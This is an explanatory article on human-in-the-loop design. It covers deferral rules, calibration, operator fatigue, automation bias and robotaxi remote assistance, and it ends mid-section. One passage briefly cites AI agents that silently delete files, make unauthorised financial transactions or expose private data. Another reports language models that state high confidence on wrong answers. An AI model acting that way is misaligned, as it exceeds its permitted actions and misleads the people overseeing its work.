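# Human-in-the-Loop Design for AI Systems

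## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

A human in the loop is a person who takes part in an automated system's decisions while the system runs. Pilots do this when they supervise an autopilot, and programmers do it when they approve an AI coding tool's commands before the tool runs them. Somebody has to choose which decisions the machine makes alone, which ones wait for a person, and what that person can see and change.

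Insurance claims are a simple case. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* (March 2026) describes how the German insurer uses AI. A customer uploads documents such as an invoice, software turns the image into text, and AI models check fields like the invoice date and the policy number against the policy data. If the system is uncertain, the claim goes to a human expert. In German pet insurance, 49.7% of claims were processed fully automatically in 2025, and simple claims were paid within a few hours.

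Employees and customers both take part in this process. The employee who decides the claims the software passes on is an *operator*, a person employed to supervise an AI system or to decide the cases it hands over. The customer is an *end user*, a person who receives the AI's output and decides what to do with it. A customer can accept the payout, correct the paperwork and send it again, or dispute the result with an employee, since Allianz promises that customers can always reach one. A customer can also cheat by *gaming* the system, which means changing one's behaviour or data to get a better output without changing what the system tries to measure. For example, a claimant might send in a fabricated photograph of spoiled food when the real food is fine. The British insurer Aviva (2026) reports that fraudsters increasingly use AI-generated images and documents. It uncovered more than 18,400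 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, though that total covers all types of claims fraud, not only those involving AI.

*Deferral* happens when the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. *Coverage* is the share of cases the system decides by itself, so 49.7% is a coverage figure. Deferral by confidence works only as well as the model's *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Of 100 claims to which a well-calibrated model assigns 80% confidence, about 80 are right. A badly calibrated model can assign high confidence to its mistakes, which then never reach the operator. An *override* occurs when a person replaces the system's output or recommendation with their own decision.

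### In, on and out of the loop

The usual three-way classification of human oversight draws heavily on the debate over robotic weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorted these weapons by their degree of human involvement. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both on its own while an operator watches and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon acts without any human input. The same categories apply easily to claims processing, where an employee may have to approve each payment, may watch the system make payments and be able to stop them, or may not be involved at all.

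Human Rights Watch counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively out of the loop. People who borrow the terms tend to omit this qualification. Major Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons, agreed that an operator who merely rubber-stamps each engagement provides no effective oversight.

One product can mix the arrangements. In the pet insurance case, the system issues confident decisions with no person in the loop and sends uncertain ones to an expert. The same insurer's Australian system for food spoilage claims started out stricter. It uses seven *agents*, which are AI systems that carry out many steps, such as running commands or making purchases, to reach a goal. When a storm cuts the power and a household's food goes bad, one agent checks the policy, another checks whether the weather matches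 the claim, another looks for signs of fraud and another works out the payout. An employee then makes the payment decision. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, from November 2025, quotes a manager saying that payout decisions are "never automated". The March 2026 account mentions only that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. The system may have changed in between, or the later description may just be looser. If the system did change, a person is now in the loop for refusals but possibly not for approvals.

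Company labels are a poor guide to these distinctions. Allianz lists "human-in-the-loop oversight" among its AI principles but describes it as designated people who monitor the AI's use and can intervene, which is a human *on* the loop under the 2012 definitions.

The technology does not settle which arrangement applies either. In the US Pentagon's vocabulary, "semi-autonomous" roughly matches in the loop and "operator-supervised" comes closest to on the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, gives the example of the Altius drone, made by the defence company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage a target.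 That is a choice about how to use the drone, and the user could reverse it. US policy did not require a human in the loop for weapons when the think tank CSIS examined it before its 2023 update, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* reports that the phrase had never appeared in Defense Department policy.

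"Can stop it" also covers a range of powers. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes an industrial plant where an AI system warns that a pump is about to fail. The plant's operator might reject the warning and keep the pump running. She might raise the pressure threshold that triggers the warning, or test the new threshold on past failures to see whether the system would still have caught them. Herrmann reserves the word "intervention" for temporary, exceptional changes, after which the system takes over again. If people have to step in repeatedly, he argues, the company should replace or reconfigure the AI.

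### Three origins of the phrase

People often mean different jobs by "a human in the loop" because the phrase reached AI by several routes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, distinguish three routes, through aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning.

In aviation, the person's job is to prevent unintended harm. The loop is a control loop, in which a machine measures something, compares it with a target, acts, and measures again. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) connects the idea to supervisory control, an engineering field in which operators program a computer now and then and receive information from it continually, while the computer closes the control loop by itself. A pilot using an autopilot is in this position, and faces a problem that Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practised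 its operator is when something goes wrong.

In the weapons tradition, the person's task is instead to authorise actions. A pilot corrects an autopilot that is misbehaving, whereas a drone operator decides whether a strike should happen at all, even if the machine is working exactly as its makers intended.

In machine learning, a human in the loop supplies information from which the model learns. Rahwan gives the example of an email user who marks a message as spam, which helps the filter sort later messages. The term also covers workers who label data before a model is deployed, and this causes confusion. Someone who tags photographs of invoices to train a claims model influences every decision it will make, but the claims are processed without that worker, who cannot stop any of them. Labelling before deployment is therefore different from keeping a person in, or on, the loop of a running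 system. Marking a message as spam does both, since the user corrects one decision and trains the filter at the same time.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the three jobs now all fall to the users of AI agents. A programmer using a coding agent has to keep it from doing damage and approve its consequential actions, and those approvals may become training material for the next model. The programmer is now both end user and operator, despite not having been hired as a supervisor.

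### Why companies keep people in

The most obvious reason to keep a human in the loop is the harm that errors can cause. Rahwan describes a credit system that turns down an adult because somebody typed the wrong age into a form, a mistake that a person might spot from the applicant's photograph. Agents can do damage that is harder to undo. Mitchell and colleagues list agents that silently delete files, carry out unauthorised financial transactions or make private data public.

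Unusual cases are another reason to keep a human in the loop, because even a model with a very low error rate will encounter situations that its makers did not foresee. The roboticist Rodney Brooks calls these the long tail in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, and gives the example of a driving system that may encounter a blizzard, a tumbleweed or a sheet of styrofoam on the road. People handle such things with general knowledge that has little to do with driving. The problem is worse for agents, because their makers build them to work without step-by-step instructions and so cannot list in advance everything they might do.

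Rahwan argues that a human in the loop also provides accountability, because somebody bears the consequences if a system causes harm and so has an incentive to prevent it. Lawmakers have started to require human involvement in health insurance decisions. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) finds that the laws of several US states differ but share the principle that insurers may use AI to assist their work but not as the sole basis for denying care. Georgia, for example, requires a licensed healthcare provider to review and approve an adverse decision that an insurer reaches with AI. The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) describes a state law, in force since July 1, 2026, that prohibits medical insurers from using AI as the final decision-maker when they review and deny claims. These rules concern refusals, much like the Australian arrangement for food claims.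 An insurer that wrongly pays a claim loses money, but a wrong refusal may leave a patient without treatment.

Finally, people produce new training data. Each time an operator settles a claim that the model could not, the company gains a labeled example of a hard case. It learns much less about the claims the model decided with high confidence, unless somebody also checks a sample of those.

These reasons for keeping a human in the loop call for rather different people. Catching serious errors takes someone with expertise, time and a clear view of the case, while accountability, in its weakest sense, takes only a name on a form. Mitchell and colleagues complain that overseeing agents falls almost entirely to users, who are told to review and double-check but have hardly any means of doing so well.

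### Brooks's observation, five years later

Brooks (2021) combines two of these considerations, the person and the consequences of error, in an often-repeated observation from *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*. Just about every successful AI deployment, he writes, either has a person somewhere in the loop or does very little harm when it fails. Brooks co-founded iRobot, whose products illustrate the point. Its Roomba vacuum cleaner could at worst miss a patch of floor, and its bomb-disposal robots in Afghanistan and Iraq always had a person giving them commands.

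The insurance cases still fit the remark in 2026. A mistake on a vet's bill costs little and the company can correct it later, so the software decides about half of the claims alone. Where a mistake can do serious harm, as in the denial of medical care, several state legislatures have passed laws requiring a person to be involved. A few examples cannot establish "just about every", but they are consistent with the remark.

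Brooks's remark has become easier to satisfy, however, and therefore less informative. In his later version, he counts the end user as the person in the loop. Someone who picks from a page of search results is doing the final filtering, and a Roomba has a handle so that its owner can lift it out of trouble. He also counts remote workers whose role the company conceals, such as the people in India who watched video of shoppers in supposedly checkout-free supermarkets. By this standard, almost any product with a customer has a human in the loop. Brooks also assumes that the person is doing something useful, which is far from certain when a user is approving an agent's fiftieth request of the afternoon.

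The clearest exceptions to Brooks's remark come from war, and they predate it. Just Security notes that the Israeli Harpy drone could detect and attack radar emitters by itself from the early 1990s. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* relays a report from June 2026 that Ukrainian forces used ten AI-controlled drones, cut off from their communications link, to identify and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. In July, Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia had flown fully autonomously, because it had cameras and an Nvidia chip on board but apparently no antenna. Both accounts come from people on one side of the war. If they are right, armies are fielding systems that have no person in the loop and whose failures can be terrible. Brooks's remark probably fits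 insurers better than armies because an insurer pays for many of its own mistakes, while a drone's failures largely harm people other than those who launch it.

### The model and the whole arrangement

A model can become more accurate while the final decisions, which also depend on operators and users, become less accurate.

Suppose an insurer uses a model to decide 1,000 claims. The model has high confidence on 500 of them and would get 490 right. It has low confidence on the other 500 and would get 410 right. If the insurer defers the low-confidence claims to human operators, who get 475 right, the model and operators together get 965 of the 1,000 claims right, compared with 900 for the model alone.

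Now suppose the insurer buys a better model that would get 920 claims right alone, with the whole improvement in the low-confidence half (430 right instead of 410). The operators notice that its suggestions are usually good and begin to accept all of them. The number of correct decisions falls from 965 to 920, so 45 more customers get a wrong decision, even though the model has improved and a person still signs off on half the claims.

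Psychologists and designers have several names for what happened to those operators. *Over-reliance* is accepting wrong AI output that the person could have rejected. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to overlook what it did not flag. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many requests for permission. Too little trust is also a problem. Herrmann points out that operators who suspect every output waste effort on needless checks and lower the performance of the whole system.

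Whether the arrangement is worthwhile also depends on how well the operators would do without the model. If they would get 950 of the 1,000 claims right unaided, then at 965 the insurer has *augmentation*, which means that people with AI do better than the people alone. It also has *synergy*, because 965 beats both the operators' 950 and the original model's 900. If a later model gets 970 right alone while the arrangement stays at 965, there is still augmentation but no longer synergy. On accuracy alone, the insurer should then let the model decide every claim. The remaining reasons to keep the operators would be legal requirements or customers who want a person to answer for a refusal.

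## When should a system hand a case to a person?

An insurer that keeps its operators still has to decide which claims to send them. If it sends them the claims on which the system's confidence falls below a threshold, the right threshold depends on the cost of an error, the cost of a review and how likely the operator is to get that particular claim right. The operator's accuracy is easy to forget, and the oldest formula for the problem leaves it out.

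### Chow's rule

The formula comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned a loss to each kind of outcome, including misreadings and refusals to read, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) set out the general rule for refusing a case, which researchers now call Chow's rule.

Let p be the probability that the model's answer to a given case is right, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. If the model decides, the expected cost is (1 − p) × E, because an error happens with probability 1 − p. If a person reviews the case, the cost is R. The review is cheaper when

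(1 − p) × E > R, or equivalently p < 1 − R/E.

If an error on a claim costs €50 and a review costs €3, the threshold is 1 − 3/50 = 0.94, so the software should send a claim to a reviewer whenever it has less than a 94% chance of being right. If an error cost €5,000, the threshold would be 99.94%. The total cost is the sum of the costs of individual cases, so choosing the cheaper option for each case minimizes the total. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the same result for any measure of loss: reject when the expected loss is at least as large as the loss from rejecting.

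For yes-or-no decisions, the rule sends cases in a middle band of probabilities to a person for review. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty for a review is a fifth of the penalty for an error. The system answers yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no when it is below 20%, and passes on everything in between. It doesn't need the exact probability, since 88% and 96% lead to the same action. The band disappears once the penalty for a review reaches half the penalty for an error, because even a random guess then has an expected penalty no higher than that of a review.

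Chow's rule implicitly assumes that the reviewer is always right. Its comparison includes a penalty for the model's mistakes, but the person's side includes only R, with no penalty for the reviewer's mistakes.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proved in *Predict Responsibly* that the rule still works under a slightly weaker assumption, that the person's expected loss is the same on every case. If operators had a 4% chance of error on every claim, each review would cost €3 plus an expected €2 in errors, and the insurer could lower the threshold from 94% to 90%. The rule can fail when the person is good at some cases and bad at others.

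### Comparing the model with the person

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for melanoma and passes uncertain cases to a doctor. The model does badly on melanomas that lack pigment, so Chow's rule would hand them over. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. For illnesses the doctor knows well, the model should hand over cases even when it is fairly confident. Similarly, if a judge treats one group of defendants unfairly and the model is less unfair to them, the system should pass fewer of that group's cases to the judge.

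*Learning to defer* differs from the older "learning to reject", which stops at the decision not to answer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the optimal rule in its simplest form. The system should defer when the person is at least as likely as the system to get that particular case right.

That version counts errors only and treats the person's time as free. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state the rule with a price for asking, which in the insurer's terms is

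defer when h − p ≥ R/E.

Handing a case to a person is worthwhile if the person's accuracy on that case, h, exceeds the model's by more than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs €50 and a review costs €3, the person must be more than 6 percentage points more accurate than the model. For a reviewer who never errs (h = 1), this reduces to Chow's rule.

The two rules can lead to different decisions for the same workload. For example, a workload might contain 10,000 claims of three kinds. Software and operators both do well on the routine claims, both do worse on the awkward ones, and the software fails on 40% of the hard ones.

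| Claims | Number | Model right | Operator right | Cost if the model decides | Cost if operators decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 7,000 | 98% | 96% | €7,000 | €35,000 |
| Awkward | 2,000 | 85% | 90% | €15,000 | €16,000 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 60% | 75% | €20,000 | €15,500 |
| All | 10,000 | | | €42,000 | €66,500 |

The operators' column includes €3 for every review. Full automation costs €42,000. Full review costs more, €66,500, mostly because operators spend their time on routine claims that the software handles better. Chow's threshold of 94% sends the awkward and hard claims to people, for a total of €38,500. The rule assumes that reviewers never err, which would put the total at only €16,000.

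Sending only the hard claims to operators lowers the total cost further, to €37,500. On the awkward claims, operators beat the software by 5 points, but they would need to beat it by 6 to justify the cost of review. Reviewing those claims costs €6,000 and prevents 100 errors, or €60 per error prevented, while an error costs only €50. Chow's threshold produces more correct decisions (94.1% against 93.1%), so an insurer that put the cost of an error above €60 would be right to review the awkward claims too.

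The result depends on the operators' accuracy. If it fell from 75% to 65% on hard claims, perhaps because too many claims arrived at once, they would beat the software by only 5 points there as well. Reviewing the hard claims would then cost €20,500, compared with €20,000 for letting the software decide, and the cheapest policy would be to review nothing. Chow's threshold would stay the same because it does not depend on h.

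### Learning where the person is better

To estimate h in practice, the company needs cases that people have decided and that have known right answers. Mozannar and Sontag's method adds "hand over" to the model's possible answers. During training, it rewards the model for choosing that answer on cases the expert got right.

Training the model and the deferral rule together can beat training them one after the other. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example with two groups of cases, the larger of which the expert classifies perfectly. A simple model trained alone tries to fit both groups and fits neither. When it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can concentrate on the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. The advantage matters most for small models, which cannot be good at everything. Developers can seldom afford to retrain today's largest models for one operator,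 so Soen and colleagues keep the model fixed and learn only the deferral rule.

With several operators, the principle hardly changes. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best system finds the person most likely to be right on the case and defers if that person is more likely to be right than the model. Training such a system is harder. If the method rewards the model for each expert who got a case right, a case that six of eight experts answered correctly counts seven times as much as it would in ordinary training. Cases that many experts get right tend to be easy, so training gives too little weight to the close calls, where the choice between person and model matters. The paper's own method estimates each expert's accuracy separately.

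### When a higher threshold makes things worse

Both rules need a value for p, and a model's confidence may be a poor estimate of it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) points out that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer.

Many companies skip the formula and raise the threshold until the automated decisions are good enough. This works only if confidence puts cases in roughly the right order. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that accuracy on the cases the system keeps never falls as the threshold rises if and only if there are "no inversion zones", meaning no band of confidence in which the model is right more often than across all the cases above it.

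Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 claims right when its confidence is between 80% and 90%, and 900 of 1,000 right when its confidence is above 90%. With a threshold of 80%, the system handles both sets and is right 92.5% of the time. Raising the threshold to 90% lowers its accuracy to 90% and sends operators 1,000 more claims, 95% of which the model would get right.

Doku concedes that the theorem is straightforward and amounts to requiring that confidence mean what it should. It is useful as a check before deployment, when developers can sort cases with known answers into bands by confidence and look for a band that outperforms those with higher confidence.

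According to Doku, whether such bands appear depends on why the model is uncertain. Sometimes it has too little data. If a pet insurer has seen only a handful of claims for a rare breed, the number of past claims is a reasonable guide to how far to trust the software. At other times circumstances have changed. If vets raise their prices, the software may misjudge the next Labrador claim even though the insurer has thousands of past ones, and relying on the count would lead the insurer to trust the software too much.

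Doku tested this on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, with a model that predicted how many stars a viewer would give. The confidence signal was the number of earlier ratings on file. For viewers new to the system, where the problem was missing data, the typical error fell from 1.057 to 1.012 stars when the system declined to predict the least certain quarter of cases. When the model learned from early ratings and had to predict later ones, the error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 when the system declined the least certain tenth, but rose to 1.035 when it declined a quarter, which was worse than predicting every case. The error rose at three of the five steps, no better than when the system declined cases at random.

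These differences are about a hundredth of a star, so their direction matters more than their size. Doku fixed most of the problem with a better measure of uncertainty, the disagreement among five copies of the model trained from different random starting points. The error then fell from 1.024 to 1.001, with one small rise along the way.

Inversions can also come from a badly built score. In a set of online advertising data, the group that a hand-tuned score labeled "low" had a higher purchase rate (9.3%) than the group it labeled "medium" (6.9%). A simple statistical model fitted to the same information ordered the groups correctly.

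A system may be able to automate few cases even if it is more accurate when it is more confident. Doku also looked at 10,000 hospital stays, which software had to match to one of 12 care pathways. Accuracy rose with each confidence band, from 23% in the lowest to 94% in the highest. But only 3% of patients were above the confidence threshold of 0.8, where the software was right 93% of the time. Staff would still have had to review the other 97%.

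### How well language models know when they are wrong

Companies increasingly use language models for this kind of work, and the simplest way to get a confidence figure from one is to ask for it. If the figures are consistently too high, a company can check how often answers marked 95% are right and adjust the threshold for handing cases to a person. But no threshold will help if the figures don't separate good answers from bad ones.

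*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline that guessed at random with calibrated confidence. Two models beat the human tester, though one tester is weak evidence for comparing models with people. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better.

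On much harder problems, a model's confidence was somewhat informative. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state its odds for each. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. The odds had an AUROC of 0.714, which means that a randomly chosen conjecture the model settled had higher odds than a randomly chosen one it did not settle about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The odds are useful for deciding what to attempt first, but a system that relied on them to decide when to hand a case to a person would still let many failures through.

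Results were worse in an audit of question-answering agents, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026). The models routinely reported 90% to 100% confidence and were right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in that top band, so a confidence threshold can separate very few of them. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its answers more widely across confidence levels. The problem is worse in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked for a percentage, report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

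A model can even be more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could tell an author's age from a piece of writing. The models tended to treat style as a sign of age, and those that made this mistake most severely did so with 73% to 88% confidence. For five of the six, confidence was either unrelated or inversely related to correctness. A company that used Gemini, GPT-4o or Grok and sent the low-confidence answers to people would have sent them the better answers and published the worse ones. Different prompts helped only when a model's confidence was already a somewhat useful guide to its reliability.

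This was one unusual task, and a pet insurer may not see the same result with invoices. But the differences between the studies are a reason to test a model's confidence on the actual work. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration may transfer poorly to specialised fields, and that a provider's update can change both the answers and the calibration. A threshold the insurer set in March may therefore be wrong in June. The analysis tested each model on only 99 short questions, and tests of this kind are still typically that small.

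### When the operator tires or drifts

Human accuracy also changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases that readers correctly clear) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A drop that large would remove the reason for people to review the insurer's hard claims.

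Two recent methods try to track changes in a person's accuracy. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) combines a running count of the person's work with a fatigue curve from psychology, which describes how accuracy changes with workload. The system learns when to defer within a limit on how many cases it may pass on. In the paper's experiments, it did better at every level of coverage than methods that assume the expert's accuracy is constant, and it generalised to experts whose fatigue patterns were not in the training data.

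Mou and colleagues assume no particular curve. Their system continually updates its estimate of the expert's reliability based on whether the expert was right on recent cases. They tested it on image labelling, with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. Compared with ordinary learning to defer, it raised the accuracy of the whole system by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, although the smallest was too small to distinguish from noise. The system also showed clear gains in a chest X-ray test with a simulated radiologist who tired over a working week. However, Mou and colleagues had exaggerated the tiredness to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the size of those gains is weak evidence of the benefit in hospitals.

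Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of the session. When the system received no feedback on whether the expert was right, it lost at most 0.36 points. An employer could probably get much of the benefit from a fixed schedule that sends the expert fewer borderline cases late in the shift. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, such as during a temporary slump.

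Mou and colleagues acknowledge that a system learning from feedback finds out whether the person is right only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring because an operator did badly in the morning, it can't detect that the operator has recovered by the afternoon. The remedy is to keep sending the operator an occasional case. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) study this problem when the available experts and their reliability change over time. Their algorithm sometimes picks an action at random, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, its average shortfall against the best fixed rule shrinks towards zero.

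The method sometimes picks answers as well as experts at random, which is acceptable in a simulation but harder to justify for a real insurance claim. Its guarantee also depends on prompt feedback, but an insurer may learn that it wrongly refused a claim only if the customer complains.

Tracking the operator's accuracy this closely also has a drawback for oversight. Mou and colleagues note that when a system estimates that its expert is tired, it makes more decisions itself, which is harmful if the model is the one making mistakes. An employer could also use the records to monitor individual workers.

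### What deferral throws away

Even with perfect estimates of p and h, deferral gives each case to one decider and ignores what the other knows. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a patient has one of four conditions, and two yes-or-no facts together determine which. The machine sees one fact, such as a summary of the vital signs, and the doctor learns the other from talking to the patient. Each fact rules out two conditions and leaves two that are equally likely, so the machine and the doctor are each right half the time on their own. No rule for choosing between them can do better than 50%, although anyone with both facts would always be right.

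They propose that the system ask the person for information instead of a verdict. The doctor supplies the missing fact, and a second model, trained to use it, makes the decision. If the doctor has time for only a limited number of questions, the system should ask about the cases where the expected gain in accuracy is largest. For example, an insurer's software that could not tell an accident from an illness might ask an operator to phone the vet for a date and then settle the claim itself. The 50% and 100% figures come from a constructed example. Real cases will usually fall in between, with some overlap in what the person and the system know. In tests with synthetic and real expert data, the method outperformed deferral when the experts could provide more than just an answer.

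When the system defers a case, it could also show the operator the model's prediction, but the evidence suggests that this can do harm.

### What people do when the system defers

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues studied photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten such photographs contain no animal, and a model can filter out most of the empty ones. On the researchers' tuning data, the model was right on 97.2% of images and individual volunteers on 96.1%. The researchers expected to be more accurate than either by sending people only the 1% of images on which the model's score fell in an uncertain middle range. They expected this to cut the time people spent from about 302 hours a month to about 3.

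They then tested how people handle the deferred images. They recruited 198 participants online and showed each 80 images, chosen so that the model was right on exactly half. Beside each image, participants saw no message, a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the note and the prediction.

Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time with only a note that the model had deferred. The researchers suggest that the note made people expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder, though they did not test this. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged across the conditions with and without the note.

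The harm came from images that the model had misjudged. On those images, showing the prediction alone lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 points compared with no message, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. On images that the model had judged correctly, it raised accuracy by 5.1 points. A plausible explanation is that about 70% of people already agreed with the model when it was right, which left few to persuade, while only 45% agreed when it was wrong, which left more to mislead. People were also more likely to follow the model when they were unsure, and deferral selects cases on which people tend to be unsure.

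The experiment also shows that h in the deferral rule should be a person's accuracy on the kind of case being deferred, because their average accuracy can greatly overstate it. Volunteers were right on 96% of ordinary images, while the experiment's participants scored around 60% on the deferred ones. The true gap is probably smaller, since the two groups were different people and the sample was harder than a normal batch. Bondi and colleagues did not expect their specific results to hold for other data or for people with more expertise.

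The closest later test is in medicine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians from nine US states to treat patients on paper. Every patient had acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of them, each with its own standard treatment. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The model had made at least one misleading prediction for three of those six. The software showed all its predictions to one group of clinicians, but hid the wrong ones and a few right ones from the other group and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

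The figures below cover only the diagnoses on which the model's predictions were wrong or withheld.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but missed treatments stayed 11 points higher than when the clinicians worked alone. The researchers point out that missing a treatment may be the worse error in this illness.

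Before starting, clinicians in the deferral group had to tick a box confirming that a deferral implied no opinion either way. Many seem to have read it as a "no" anyway. A doctor who sees "pneumonia: likely" beside "heart failure: the model defers to you" may treat the pneumonia and move on. Bondi's participants faced a single question, with nothing else on the screen to draw their attention, which may explain why the same kind of message helped them. The clinicians rated cases with a deferral as slightly harder, which fits Bondi and colleagues' guess about how people interpret the message, but this did not make them more accurate.

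The study used hypothetical patients in an online survey, and the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or boredom may account for part of the decline. The drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, although the rise in missed treatments was. Missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before and by 13 points among the others, which suggests that experience or training could help. But the clinicians with prior experience were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers had not designed the study to compare subgroups.

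Developers commonly evaluate deferral by simulation. They combine the model's answers on the cases it keeps with the answers people had already given to the other cases without any AI, and report the overall accuracy. For Jabbour's clinicians, this method would have assumed 62% accuracy, but the observed figure was 55%. If the insurer's operators lost the same 7 points on hard claims, they would be right 68% of the time instead of 75%. Review would still save money, but €1,000 instead of €4,500.

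## What happens when a machine asks a remote operator for help?

An insurance claim can wait overnight for an operator, but a car that stops to request help may be blocking a street with a passenger inside, so the speed of the answer matters as well as its accuracy. Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, are the best-documented example of machines that need quick answers.

The industry calls this help *remote assistance*. At Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, operators can send a truck information or advice but cannot steer it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares them to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, objects to a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish, while a Waymo operator answers one car's question and then takes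 the next request from any car in the fleet.

### One request, step by step

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern. The car asks an operator which lane the cones are meant to close. The operator can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, look at a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and rewind the footage.

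The operator then answers the question. In harder cases the operator can mark a lane as closed, tell the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path. The car checks the advice against its current sensor data and decides whether to follow it. In a video Waymo published, a car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it, then moves once the road is clear. If the car still cannot continue, a roadside crew collects it.

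A Waymo car keeps driving, or keeps looking for a solution, while it waits for an answer. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo wrote that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that the car usually settles the question before the operator replies. The car sometimes asks as an extra check even when it could confidently go ahead.

The operator supplies a fact or a suggestion and the car makes the decision, so this is not quite deferral. It resembles a proposal by Pugnana and colleagues, in which a system asks a person for missing information instead of a decision.

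Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 operators are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half work in the United States and half in the Philippines. The median one-way delay between car and operator is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for the overseas ones. These delays include only the time a signal takes to travel, not the wait for a free operator or the time the operator needs to look at the scene.

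A quarter-second delay between a car and its remote operator matters little when the car drives itself. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road near her school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. No operator took part in the braking, and Waymo does not intend remote assistance to be used for avoiding collisions. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that an operator in Michigan called 911 after the crash and later directed the car to the kerb.

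### When the operator can drive

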